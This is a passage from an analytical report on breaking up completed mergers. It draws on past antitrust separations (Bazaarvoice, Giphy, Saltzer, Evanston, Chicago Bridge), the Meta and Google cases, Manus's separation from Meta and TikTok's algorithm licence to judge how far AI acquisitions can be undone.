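Kwoka presented these arguments to competition officials in 2022, and the OECD's *Summary of the discussion of the Roundtable on Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022) records two responses. The economist Aviv Nevo thought break-ups were probably more feasible than businesses claim, but very difficult to manage, and suggested that threatening a break-up might work better than carrying it out. The competition lawyer Fiona Carlin agreed that companies reorganise constantly, but said that the incentives are different when a regulator forces a separation.

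The supermarket study supports Carlin's objection. In most cases Dong and colleagues examined, a change of owner unrelated to a divestiture order had almost no effect on a store's performance, so changing hands alone does not explain why divested stores did badly. A company that sells a business by choice usually wants a good price and has reason to keep the business working, while a company ordered to sell may gain if the business fails.

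The 2021 and 2025 papers are partly about different questions. Authorities may be able to separate merged companies even if many of the separated businesses later disappear. But the papers also differ on how well the remedies work. In 2021 Kwoka and Valletti wrote that break-ups of completed mergers most often restored "a good measure of competition", drawing on a small number of cases they described in detail. When they later followed the assets across 48 cases, nearly half had left the market and they could not assess the rest. The later finding deserves more weight because it does not depend on a few chosen examples. Because of that finding, they now advise authorities to rely mainly on stopping harmful mergers before they close.

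### How far the figures apply to AI

These studies include only mergers that an agency chose to challenge, and most challenges came early. Of the 47 actions in the 2021 paper, only three came more than three years after the merger. In most of the others, the agency had probably begun investigating before the deal closed, and the companies had integrated little. The success rates therefore leave out harmful mergers that looked too difficult to undo. In one hospital case, for example, the FTC decided against ordering a sale because too much time had passed. The database behind *Merger Enforcement Statistics* (2023) also omits unchallenged mergers, although it lists every US challenge to a completed merger from 2001 to 2020.

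The published rates are therefore probably too optimistic for an AI developer that a platform has thoroughly absorbed. They also have some bias in the other direction, because many of the challenged mergers were so small that the companies didn't have to report them. Small businesses often fail whoever owns them, and a large AI developer with paying customers might be more likely to survive.

Survival is also a weak measure of success, because a business can survive without being much of a competitor, as the shrunken supermarkets did. Inflection was still operating months after its deal with Microsoft, so it would have passed a survival test at that point. The FTC's 2017 test is closer to what a competition authority wants to know, but its time scale suits slower industries. A supermarket that takes four years to recover its position is still selling groceries in the same place, whereas an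 AI developer that took four years would have to catch up with several generations of newer models.

The studies also contain almost no evidence about removing a capability that the acquirer has gained. A chain that sells a store no longer has the store, so researchers can focus on how well the buyer does. A platform that divests an AI developer could still have copies of the models and everything it learned from the deal, even if the divestiture fully met the FTC's test.

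A few past cases involved information. The FTC made the media company Hearst sell the drug-information business Medi-Span three years after Hearst bought it, and both companies' services were still running two decades later. This suggests a data business can become independent again, at least if customers keep paying for updates. It does not show that Hearst gave up what it had learned while it owned Medi-Span.

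The conditions for success probably apply to AI better than the percentages do, and licence-and-hire deals meet few of them. Regulators are less likely to act quickly on a deal they were not notified about. Once the staff have left, the developer may no longer be an ongoing business that anyone could buy. Any returned technology would most obviously go to the original company, but Kwoka and Valletti found that assets survived less often when they went back to the original owner.

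An outright acquisition has a better chance of being undone if the platform has kept the developer running as a separate company with its own staff and customers. The authority would still need a capable buyer, and training competitive models costs so much that the most capable buyers may be other platforms. Selling the developer to another platform could keep it operating but would not make it independent.

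## Why did some separations succeed and others fail?

Five older cases are useful comparisons for AI deals. They involved online product reviews, animated images, a group of physicians, a hospital, and storage tanks for liquefied gas. In four of them the authority ordered a separation, and in the fifth it found the merger illegal but left it in place.

### Bazaarvoice: handing over more than the company had bought

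On 12 June 2012 Bazaarvoice bought PowerReviews for $168.2 million. Both companies sold software that shopping sites use to collect and show customer reviews, and PowerReviews was Bazaarvoice's only serious competitor. The Justice Department sued seven months later, and in January 2014 a federal judge ruled that the purchase broke section 7 of the Clayton Act. The two sides agreed on a remedy in April. According to the Department of Justice's *Consent Motion to Enter Third Amended [Proposed] Final Judgment* (2014), the sale of PowerReviews closed in July, about 25 months after the original purchase.

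The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2014) explains why selling the old PowerReviews business alone would have produced a weak competitor. Bazaarvoice had done only minimal maintenance on the PowerReviews software since the purchase. It had also gained access to PowerReviews' trade secrets, which it could use in its own research. Its market share had grown because shops whose contracts came up for renewal had no other significant supplier.

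The judgment therefore required Bazaarvoice to help the buyer, its new rival, in several ways. Syndication, the service that passes reviews between manufacturers' and retailers' websites, works best on a large network, which a new owner would not have. So Bazaarvoice had to give the buyer's customers access to its own network, at cost, for four years. It also had to provide support services for up to a year.

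Unusually, the judgment let Bazaarvoice keep what it had learned from PowerReviews and gave the buyer access to what Bazaarvoice had learned since acquiring the company. Bazaarvoice had to waive trade-secret restrictions for any current or former employee the buyer hired, and it could not obstruct the hiring. It also had to license its review-related patents at no ongoing cost and list the improvements it had made to its own software since the acquisition.

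Other terms dealt with customers. For a limited period, Bazaarvoice had to let its own customers switch to the buyer without suing them for breach of contract. It could not try to win back those who moved for six months after the sale. Until the sale, it could not transfer PowerReviews customers to its own software and had to encourage them to stay with PowerReviews.

An earlier version of the remedy would also have required Bazaarvoice to license a copy of its own latest platform to the buyer if fewer than 80% of the old PowerReviews customers were still using PowerReviews' software. The Justice Department gave up this safeguard in return for a quick sale because it expected more customers to leave if the litigation continued.

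Viewpoints, a smaller reviews company, bought PowerReviews for about $30 million, less than a fifth of what Bazaarvoice had paid. Bazaarvoice's chief executive told Digital Commerce 360 that Viewpoints already served both consumers and businesses. Viewpoints took the PowerReviews name and competed under it until 1WorldSync, a company that distributes product information, bought the business in 2023.

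The Bazaarvoice judgment achieved three of the four kinds of undoing. It gave the business a new owner, separate operations and enough help to compete, but Bazaarvoice kept whatever it had gained from its rival's trade secrets. In an AI case, an authority could take the same approach by requiring the platform to give its improved models to the company buying the developer and to release the engineers who built them.

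### Giphy: a business that stayed separate

Facebook, now Meta, bought Giphy in May 2020 for a reported $400 million. Giphy runs a library of GIFs (short animated images) that people search from inside messaging and social media apps. In June 2020 the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, imposed a hold-separate order, which kept Giphy apart from Meta during the review. In November 2021 it ordered Meta to sell Giphy.

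The CMA was concerned that Meta could cut off rival apps such as Snapchat and TikTok from Giphy's library, or demand more of their users' data in return for access. It was also concerned about the loss of a potential competitor. Giphy had begun selling advertising in the United States and might have come to compete with Meta in Britain, but Meta closed that business at the time of the merger.

Meta appealed, and in June 2022 a specialist tribunal upheld the CMA's main reasoning but found that the CMA had wrongly withheld some evidence from Meta. The CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion in October 2022. Meta then agreed to sell, and in June 2023 the stock-image company Shutterstock bought Giphy for $53 million, 37 months after Facebook's purchase.

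Meta's sale of Giphy to Shutterstock was simple because Giphy still had its own product, staff and technology, and another owner could provide anything it needed from Meta. But Meta had shut down Giphy's advertising business before the hold-separate order took effect, so the order could not restore it and Shutterstock would have to rebuild it.

Giphy's price fell by about 87%. Some of that reflects a general fall in the value of technology companies between 2020 and 2023, and Meta may have been willing to pay for benefits that no other owner would get. While Meta owned it, Giphy also told the CMA that GIFs were going out of fashion and that no suitable buyer existed. A company that wants to keep a business has good reason to make this argument, which also makes the business harder to sell.

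Meta lost little it needed when it sold Giphy, because it signed a contract at closing that kept Giphy's images available in its apps. The sale could work even if Meta kept what it had learned from Giphy, because the CMA was concerned about control over the library and the loss of a possible advertising rival. A sale would achieve less if a platform had absorbed an AI developer's models and methods.

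### Saltzer: a business made of people

Saltzer Medical Group, in Nampa, was Idaho's largest independent multispecialty physician group. St. Luke's, a hospital system based in nearby Boise, took it over at the end of 2012. The deal was somewhat like a licence-and-hire deal, in that St. Luke's bought Saltzer's equipment and other assets, and Saltzer's physicians agreed to provide services to St. Luke's for five years. Saltzer also received $9 million that it could keep even if the deal was undone.

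Two rival hospitals sued to stop St. Luke's from acquiring Saltzer. The judge let the deal close, partly because integration would be slow enough that a later order could reverse it. The FTC and Idaho brought their own case in March 2013. In January 2014 the judge found that the merged group employed about 80% of the primary-care physicians in Nampa and ordered St. Luke's to divest Saltzer completely.

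St. Luke's argued that Saltzer would be too weak after a separation to restore competition. Seven surgeons had left for a competing hospital before the deal closed, and Saltzer had depended on their income. The judge thought the $9 million would help the group survive on its own. St. Luke's also offered to let insurers negotiate with Saltzer separately while it remained part of the hospital system, but the judge rejected the offer. A federal appeals court upheld the order in February 2015.

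The separation itself took until 2017, when the health technology company Change Healthcare became Saltzer's business partner and the owner of its non-medical operations. Saltzer expanded its clinics, and in 2020 Change sold it to Intermountain, a large hospital system based in Utah. In January 2024 Intermountain announced that it would wind Saltzer down.

Saltzer therefore passed the kind of survival test that researchers apply after two to four years, but later disappeared. The merger can't be blamed for everything that followed, because seven years and two owners came in between. Still, the long separation carried a risk that the other cases mostly lacked. A court could order St. Luke's to release the group, but each physician could still stay with St. Luke's, join another hospital or retire, and patients often follow their physicians. An AI developer's staff are also free to leave, and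 usually have more employers competing for them.

The surgeons' departure also matters for AI. They left before the deal closed, so even a ban on integration from the first day would have come too late to keep them.

### Evanston and Chicago Bridge: two answers to heavy integration

On 1 January 2000, Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which owned two hospitals north of Chicago, merged with a third, Highland Park Hospital. The FTC did not bring a case until February 2004. In 2005, an FTC judge ordered the group to sell Highland Park. In August 2007, the FTC's commissioners agreed that the merger was illegal and had led to substantially higher prices, but they overturned the order to sell.

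By then the hospitals had been merged for more than seven years. The group had invested heavily in Highland Park, opened a heart surgery programme there and put all three hospitals on one electronic patient record system. The commissioners feared that separating Highland Park would undo some of these improvements and harm patients. They stressed that divestiture was still the normal remedy and that other merged companies should not expect the same treatment.

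Instead, they ordered the group to set up separate negotiating teams, so that an insurer could bargain for Highland Park without also bargaining for the other two hospitals. This arrangement was weak because the same owner would still receive the money if an insurer rejected Highland Park's price and sent patients to Evanston. That owner's successor, Endeavor Health, still owns Highland Park.

Chicago Bridge & Iron had also combined its business with the one it bought, but the FTC reached the opposite conclusion. In February 2001 the company bought two divisions of Pitt-Des Moines, its main American competitor in building large tanks for liquefied natural gas and other very cold substances, knowing that the FTC was investigating the deal. The FTC filed its complaint that October and decided the case in December 2004.

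Almost nothing of the old Pitt-Des Moines business remained to sell. Chicago Bridge had finished many of the contracts it had taken over and had combined the acquired engineers with its own. The FTC decided that selling only the surviving assets would not create a real competitor, so it ordered Chicago Bridge to split its tank business into two companies, each able to compete alone, and to sell one. The order covered staff and customer contracts as well as equipment, because a tank builder with no recent work would struggle to win more.

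Chicago Bridge appealed, arguing that the order made it give up more than it had bought. A federal appeals court upheld the order in January 2008. Later that year, nearly eight years after the merger, Chicago Bridge transferred assets and expertise to Matrix Service, an Oklahoma company that already built other kinds of tanks. Matrix later won work on tanks for liquefied natural gas, so the order did produce a new competitor, although customers had gone without one in the meantime.

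The outcomes differed partly because of the industries involved. Dividing a tank builder mainly harms its owner, while dividing a hospital system can harm patients. The FTC also approached the cases differently. In Evanston, it weighed what Highland Park would lose if separated, while in Chicago Bridge it asked what a new company would need.

An AI remedy like the one in Chicago Bridge would have an advantage because a trained model is easy to copy, which makes it cheaper to equip a new competitor. The buyer would still need people who understood the model and enough computing power to train the next one.

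### Meta and Google in court, 2025 and 2026

Since these cases, US courts have rejected all three government attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). The three losses are less informative than they look, because the courts rejected the break-ups for different reasons and had not found an acquisition illegal in any of the cases.

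The FTC's case against Meta came closest to testing an old merger. In December 2020 the agency sued over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, seeking to make Meta give up both. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved an unlawful monopoly in what the FTC called "personal social networking" (Skadden, *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025). He counted YouTube and TikTok among Meta's competitors.

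The FTC accused Meta of monopolisation, which requires proof of monopoly power. The judge held that the agency had to show Meta had monopoly power at the time of trial, regardless of its position in earlier years. The FTC failed to show this, so he did not have to decide whether Meta could separate Instagram or WhatsApp from the rest of its business.

The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Its main argument is that the judge should have assessed the market as it was when the FTC sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta replied in August that posts from friends now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October.

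The market changed in the nearly five years between the FTC's complaint and the judgment. If the ruling stands, a company in a fast-moving industry such as AI may win simply because the case took so long. An agency can reduce that risk by suing under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which does not require a monopoly, as the Justice Department did against Bazaarvoice. The agency would still have to persuade a judge that the harm had not faded.

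In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome, a web browser the company had built itself. He refused in September 2025, reasoning that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions and that a sale would be messy and risky. He ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, but let it keep paying for default placement.

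Both sides have appealed. In its July 2026 brief, the government challenged the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments complained that Google remained "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

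Google's advertising business is more closely connected to mergers, because part of it came from Google's 2008 purchase of DoubleClick. That purchase gave Google the basis of both DFP, a tool that websites use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two products together, but that the government had not shown the DoubleClick purchase itself to be anticompetitive.

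The government asked the court to make Google sell AdX and, if that proved insufficient, most of DFP. On 2 September 2026 the judge rejected both requests. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which criticises the ruling, reports that the judge thought a break-up would be too complex and require too much work from Google, and that rules on its conduct could achieve the same result. She also considered that AI might disrupt the kind of web advertising at issue. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* adds another consideration, that new rules could take effect sooner than a sale delayed by years of appeals.

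She also objected that the government had not secured a buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business in detail. This is hard for the government to resolve, because a buyer has little reason to pay for that examination until a court has ordered a sale. In the Bazaarvoice case, the search for a buyer began after the judge had ruled and took only a few months. AdX is much larger and more closely connected to its owner's other products, but the example shows that a sale can succeed even if no buyer has been secured before the ruling.

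Google will instead have to make AdX and DFP work with competing products, including the open-source bidding system Prebid (Department of Justice, 2026). It must also share data and may not favour its own services when it bids for advertising space. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee the rules, which will last six years rather than the fifteen the government wanted. The Department of Justice called the result "substantial relief" but in mid-September was still considering its options, including an appeal.

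Whether such rules work depends heavily on the company that has to follow them. Kwoka and Valletti describe the US order that required Microsoft to document how its desktop and server software communicated, so that competitors could connect to it. Microsoft was supposed to finish within three years, but it said it had trouble finding qualified staff, and the government extended the order repeatedly. Nine and a half years after the original order, the Justice Department accepted the work as "substantially complete", with hundreds of technical issues unresolved.

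A court overseeing an AI platform would face a worse version of the same difficulty. It might order the platform to give a former partner access to its models on fair terms, but the models would change every few months. The court would also rely on the platform's own engineers to explain what was possible. Google used that advantage in its brief after the advertising trial, noting that the government's chief technical expert had admitted Google's engineers understood the products better than the expert did.

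### Why a seller may weaken what it has to sell

As the supermarket divestitures suggested, a company ordered to sell a business may gain enough from that business doing badly to make up for a lower sale price. Suppose a strong buyer offers $60 million for the business and a weak one offers $40 million. If competition from the strong buyer would reduce the seller's profits by $50 million more than competition from the weak one, the seller is $30 million better off selling to the weak buyer. The sale price hardly matters to a platform whose AI products bring in billions.

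The seller can act on this incentive long before any sale. Charles River Associates' *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023) warns that companies that fear a later challenge may integrate more than efficiency requires, to make separation harder. They may also hide the merger's harm, for instance by delaying price rises. Deliberate over-integration is difficult to prove because most buyers combine systems and teams for ordinary reasons. An AI platform would find it especially easy to justify, because training one model on all its data is often the best engineering choice.

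An acquirer can also weaken a business by neglecting it. Bazaarvoice did only minimal maintenance on the PowerReviews software, perhaps simply because few companies want to develop two versions of the same product, but the effect on a future buyer was the same as if it had intended harm. Similar neglect would weaken an AI developer's product faster.

When it sells, the company can favour the weakest buyer that officials will accept. Wolters, in *Courting Chaos in Market Competition*, notes that several buyers have gone bankrupt soon after a divestiture. The authority does not normally learn who else made an offer, so it can judge only whether the proposed buyer is adequate. Wolters proposes making companies disclose every bid so that officials can compare the chosen buyer with the rejected ones.

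That would help in choosing a buyer but would not improve the assets, since all the bidders would be bidding for the same weakened business. It would also help little if there were only one serious bidder, as there may be for an AI developer.

A company that sells a business can still sue it over patents, hire back its staff or win back its customers after the sale. The Bazaarvoice judgment restricted patent suits and efforts to win back customers, and it protected the buyer's hiring. The Justice Department had seen a warning sign in press reports that Bazaarvoice had sued two customers outside the United States for switching to a competitor.

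### What made the difference

| Case | Closed, ordered, separated | Condition of the business at the order | Required beyond a sale | Buyer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazaarvoice and PowerReviews | June 2012, January 2014 (ruling), July 2014 | Neglected software, but many customers left | Patents, know-how, network access, support, freedom for customers to switch | Viewpoints, a smaller reviews company | Competed for more than eight years before its next sale |
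| Meta and Giphy | May 2020, November 2021, June 2023 | Separate, without its advertising business | Separate operation until the sale | Shutterstock | Still running, with Meta as a customer |
| St. Luke's and Saltzer | December 2012, January 2014, 2017 | Physicians still a recognisable group, but without key surgeons | Complete separation | Change Healthcare | Sold again in 2020; owner announced closure in 2024 |
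| Evanston and Highland Park | January 2000, no sale ordered in the 2007 decision, never | Fully combined | Separate negotiations with insurers | None | Still under common ownership |
| Chicago Bridge and Pitt-Des Moines | February 2001, December 2004, 2008 | Contracts finished, staff mixed | Creation of a second viable business | Matrix Service | Matrix entered the market |

Keeping the acquired business separate seems to matter most. Giphy took a year longer to sell than PowerReviews, but its new owner needed far less help because Meta had not been free to absorb it. Delay makes a separation harder mainly when the companies use the time to integrate. It has some effect even without integration, since staff leave, customers move and products age.

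How long a separation order takes to carry out matters as much as how soon it is issued. Courts ruled against both Bazaarvoice and St. Luke's in January 2014. PowerReviews had a new owner six months later, but Saltzer did not get one for about three years. Bazaarvoice chose not to appeal and accepted a sale within days of the final judgment. An AI developer that spent three years waiting for a court would probably have lost most of its researchers.

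A capable buyer can make up for a good deal of earlier integration. Matrix already knew how to build and sell tanks, so it needed specialised expertise rather than a complete company. Viewpoints likewise knew the reviews business. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a buyer with its own research team and computing power.

Transitional help matters when the separated business still relies on its former owner. Giphy needed little, but PowerReviews could not have offered customers a competitive service without Bazaarvoice's network. An AI developer might need computing power, user data and access to the platform's app store for years. Such help leaves the separated business dependent on a competitor that would prefer it to fail. For this reason, the Justice Department set time limits on the services and appointed a trustee to monitor them.

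Five cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed, and several of the factors tend to occur together. For example, a business that has stayed separate is easier to value, attracts better buyers and gives its owner fewer chances to weaken it.

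## What happened when governments ordered Manus and TikTok separated from their owners?

In the older cases that ended in a separation, a new owner arrived two to eight years after the original purchase. Manus, which makes AI agents, left Meta after about eight months. TikTok's American business, whose most valuable asset was a trained model, changed hands more than five years after President Trump first ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it.

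### Manus's eight months at Meta

Engineers at Butterfly Effect Technology, a Beijing company, developed the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its subscriptions brought in more than $100 million a year.

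Manus did not have its own large language model. Zhan Kai, a lawyer cited in Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), said its technology was in the software layers above the model, which interpret a user's request, plan the steps, call other software and store earlier work. Engineers call such software a harness. Meta was therefore mainly buying code, customers and a team.

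Meta completed the purchase on 29 December 2025. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but neither company has disclosed it. Meta said it would bring the team into its wider AI organisation (Fortune, 2025). Manus's staff moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Meta employees used Manus for internal projects. Meta also shared tools and data with Manus, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

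On 8 January, ten days after the purchase, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check the deal against rules on technology exports, outbound investment and data transfers. In March the authorities summoned two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and restricted them from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026). The Chambers analysis, however, notes that the original Wall Street Journal report described guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and that the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The parties discussed concessions that might have saved the deal, such as the founders' departure.

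On 27 April China's security-review office issued its order. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) translates the main part as a decision to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations". The Chinese text refers to the Manus "project" and names no company. "Project" could cover technology, data and people as well as shares, but the office did not say what it included. O'Melveny noted that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by then.

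Beijing's practical demands are known only from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. According to their account, as summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, the companies had several weeks to restore all Chinese assets, and Meta had to remove any transferred data and technology from its systems or face possible penalties. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* pointed out that it was unclear what counted as a Chinese asset in a company incorporated in Singapore.

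If that account is right, Chinese officials demanded more than the authorities did in any of the older cases, because they also wanted the buyer to lose what it had gained. The Justice Department let Bazaarvoice keep what it had learned from PowerReviews, and the CMA wanted Giphy to have a new owner.

At the start of June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems and stopped employees from using Manus for internal work. A Bloomberg story, republished by News Times as *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, describes a memo telling Meta staff that the company was "sunsetting" Manus. The memo told them to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and start no new ones. It seems to have concerned only Meta's own use of the product. The public service kept running and gained features, including data from the web-traffic company Similarweb and functions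 from the e-commerce company Shopify.

The separation affected customers in August. *A Note to Our Users* (Manus, 2026), dated 11 August, announced that Manus would delete everything certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Those users could back up their data until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time. Manus would then delete the data over two days, during which they would have no access, and they could upload their backups from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name.

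This procedure looks odd because users who followed it ended up with the same files in the same product. Manus has not explained it, but the reason may be legal, since the data collected under Meta's ownership would be gone and each user would have chosen to give a new copy to an independent company.

On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations, with the founding team still in charge. The announcement came just over four months after the order, well past the reported deadline of several weeks.

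### What came back, and what may have stayed

Meta had already paid Manus's investors, so reversing the sale required about $2 billion. In May, Manus's three founders were discussing raising around $1 billion from outside and perhaps adding their own money. By mid-June, the plan had shifted towards a buyback by early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

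The most specific sign that the buyback took place is in *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It cites earlier reports that Tencent took over the stake of Benchmark, an American venture firm, and so became the largest outside institutional investor. Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in October, and AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) lists Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund among its existing investors. That would be hard to explain if Meta still owned the company. But no published document gives the buyback price, the terms or the full list of shareholders, so Meta may have kept some contractual right.

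The operational separation is better documented. Meta put up its barrier in June, and Manus announced its independence in September. In June, Manus users could still connect their accounts to Instagram and Meta's Ads Manager, so The Next Web questioned how complete the separation was. These links are weak evidence that it was incomplete, because Manus offered similar ones to Gmail and GitHub, and many independent software companies connect to Meta's services. The number of the roughly 100 employees who returned would be more useful, but Manus has said only that its founders still lead the company.

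There is good evidence that Manus works as an independent developer. On 28 September it released Manus 2.0, which has a new harness. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the harness is supposed to cut the amount of text the underlying models process by 23.2% on some tasks and run more than 28% faster. The company also released Cue, which gives a personal agent its own email account and digital wallet. The October funding reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. Giphy, by contrast, had lost most of its value by the time Meta sold it.

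Manus's annualized revenue had also grown, from about $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million at the end of June. This suggests that neither the integration nor the months of uncertainty drove customers away. But Meta still owned Manus throughout that period, so the increase doesn't show how Manus does without Meta. Later revenue figures, covering the data deletion and the first months of independence, would be a better test.

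Manus is also no longer the company that Meta bought. In 2025 it had wound down its Chinese operations, and an American firm had led its latest funding round. In October 2026 it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and was preparing a product for the Chinese market. It has reportedly considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock-market listing in 2027 or later. The Chambers analysis interprets the order partly as protection for China's AI industry. If that is right, this outcome may have suited Beijing better than restoring Manus to exactly what it was before the sale.

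No comparable evidence shows that Meta lost what it had gained. Neither company nor the Chinese authorities appear to have published any check that Meta removed Manus's code or data from its systems, and no report names an outside inspector. China's rules provide for officials to supervise how companies carry out such an order, so a confidential check may have taken place. The August deletion does not show whether Meta removed this material, because it applied to user accounts in Manus's own service and the announcement did not mention copies held by Meta.

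Even a thorough search of Meta's systems would not find what its employees had learned from using Manus. They had five months to use it on real work and see where it did well and where it failed. The memo instructing them to move "Manus projects" onto Meta's systems probably referred to work they had done with the product, such as reports and prototypes. If so, the memo is not evidence that Meta copied Manus's source code, although Meta did keep some of what Manus had helped it produce.

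On 8 September, a week after Manus became independent, Meta launched its own agent, Muse. Users downloaded it more than five million times in its first 22 days, according to 虎嗅网, which describes it as a competitor to Manus outside China. Deutscher attributes Muse to an in-house effort that Meta stepped up after the deal failed. No source shows that Muse uses Manus's technology, and the timing is weak evidence that it does, since Meta had been building AI models and assistants for years before it bought Manus. But Muse limits what the order could achieve for competition, because even if Meta deleted every file it got from Manus, Manus now competes with a platform that can promote its own agent to billions of users.

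### Why the order took effect so quickly

Meta could not delay the separation by appealing, because under Chinese law a security-review decision is final and the parties cannot challenge it in court. In the Saltzer case, the appeal alone took about a year. The lack of an appeal made the Manus separation faster, but the parties never received the office's reasons and had no way to correct a mistake such as the one that led the EU to order Illumina to give up Grail.

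The authorities also had power over the founders. Manus's chief executive could not leave China, because of either a formal ban or strongly worded advice, and Meta would have struggled to build its agent business around Manus while he was kept there. The founders had strong reasons to help reverse the deal. A competition authority in the United States or Europe has no such power over individuals in a merger case, so it could not count on the same cooperation.

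Meta had its own reasons to comply. It had about $70 billion in cash, so it could have absorbed the loss of the whole purchase price. It also had business at risk in China. Its apps are blocked there, but many Chinese companies pay to advertise on them to customers abroad. Meta's revenue from China was $18.35 billion in 2024, according to its annual report, about nine times the reported price of Manus. No report shows that this revenue influenced Meta's decision.

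Willing buyers were just as important. In many of the older cases, the authority had to look for a capable buyer. Here, HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent already knew the company and were ready to cooperate. They may have wanted to stay on good terms with Beijing, but the price was attractive too. If they paid about $2 billion in the summer, their purchase had doubled in value within months, based on the valuation reported in September. If Manus had lost customers under Meta, the buyers might not have wanted it back at the original price, and Meta would have had to accept less or keep a business it was not allowed to own.

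Manus was also easy to separate. It had about 100 employees and its own name, app and paying subscribers, and it had worked with Meta's systems for only five months before the barrier went up. Its product ran on language models but did not include one, and no report suggests that Meta had trained its own models on Manus's work. The imaginary developer Alder had already lost that advantage three months after its purchase.

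Other governments could reproduce some of these conditions. An authority that starts within ten days and finishes within months will usually find a team and a product to separate, and it does not need to detain anyone to separate them. But investors in Chinese AI companies told the Wall Street Journal that interventions like China's could drive foreign backers away. Founders may also respond by leaving China earlier, before they have anything to sell.

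### TikTok: a licensed copy of the algorithm

TikTok's American business grew out of another completed purchase. In November 2017 a subsidiary of ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular in the United States, and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, reviewed the purchase after it had closed, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American assets and hand over the user data. ByteDance sued, and the government did not enforce the order. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar TikTok from American app stores and hosting services unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then postponed its enforcement several times.

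The recommendation algorithm was the asset that made TikTok difficult to sell. It predicts how likely each user is to watch, like or share each of many videos, and shows the ones with the best scores. It then uses the user's reactions to improve its predictions. A working copy therefore consists of ByteDance's code and the trained weights, and it needs a constant supply of new reactions to stay accurate.

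ByteDance could not sell the algorithm without Beijing's approval, because in August 2020 China had added this kind of recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance also used related technology in its other apps and did not want to give it up. A licence offered a way around both problems. In September 2025, after talks between the American and Chinese governments, a senior Chinese internet regulator said the outline agreement included licensing the algorithm. ByteDance would keep the original, and a new American company would run a copy.

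That company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began operating on 22 January 2026. It committed to retraining the algorithm on data from American users, but its announcement did not specify whether it would train new weights from scratch using only ByteDance's code or fine-tune ByteDance's trained weights. Both methods keep ByteDance's design for the system. With training from scratch, everything the model learns about viewers comes from the new data. Fine-tuning is cheaper and keeps the recommendations good from the first day, but it carries over some of what the model learned before.

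Control of the American business is now divided:

| Part of the business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each; ByteDance holds 19.9%; other investors hold the rest |
| Original algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it |
| Retraining, testing and updating the American copy | The joint venture |
| Servers for the algorithm and American user data | Oracle |
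| Content moderation in the United States | The joint venture |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok companies still under ByteDance |
| Links with TikTok in other countries | TikTok companies still under ByteDance |

People disagree about whether this is a real separation. The 2024 law requires a sale to end any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation in running a recommendation algorithm. The president decides whether a deal meets that standard, and in September 2025 Trump decided that this one did. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had warned that a licence could leave the new company relying on ByteDance's algorithm and open to Chinese influence.

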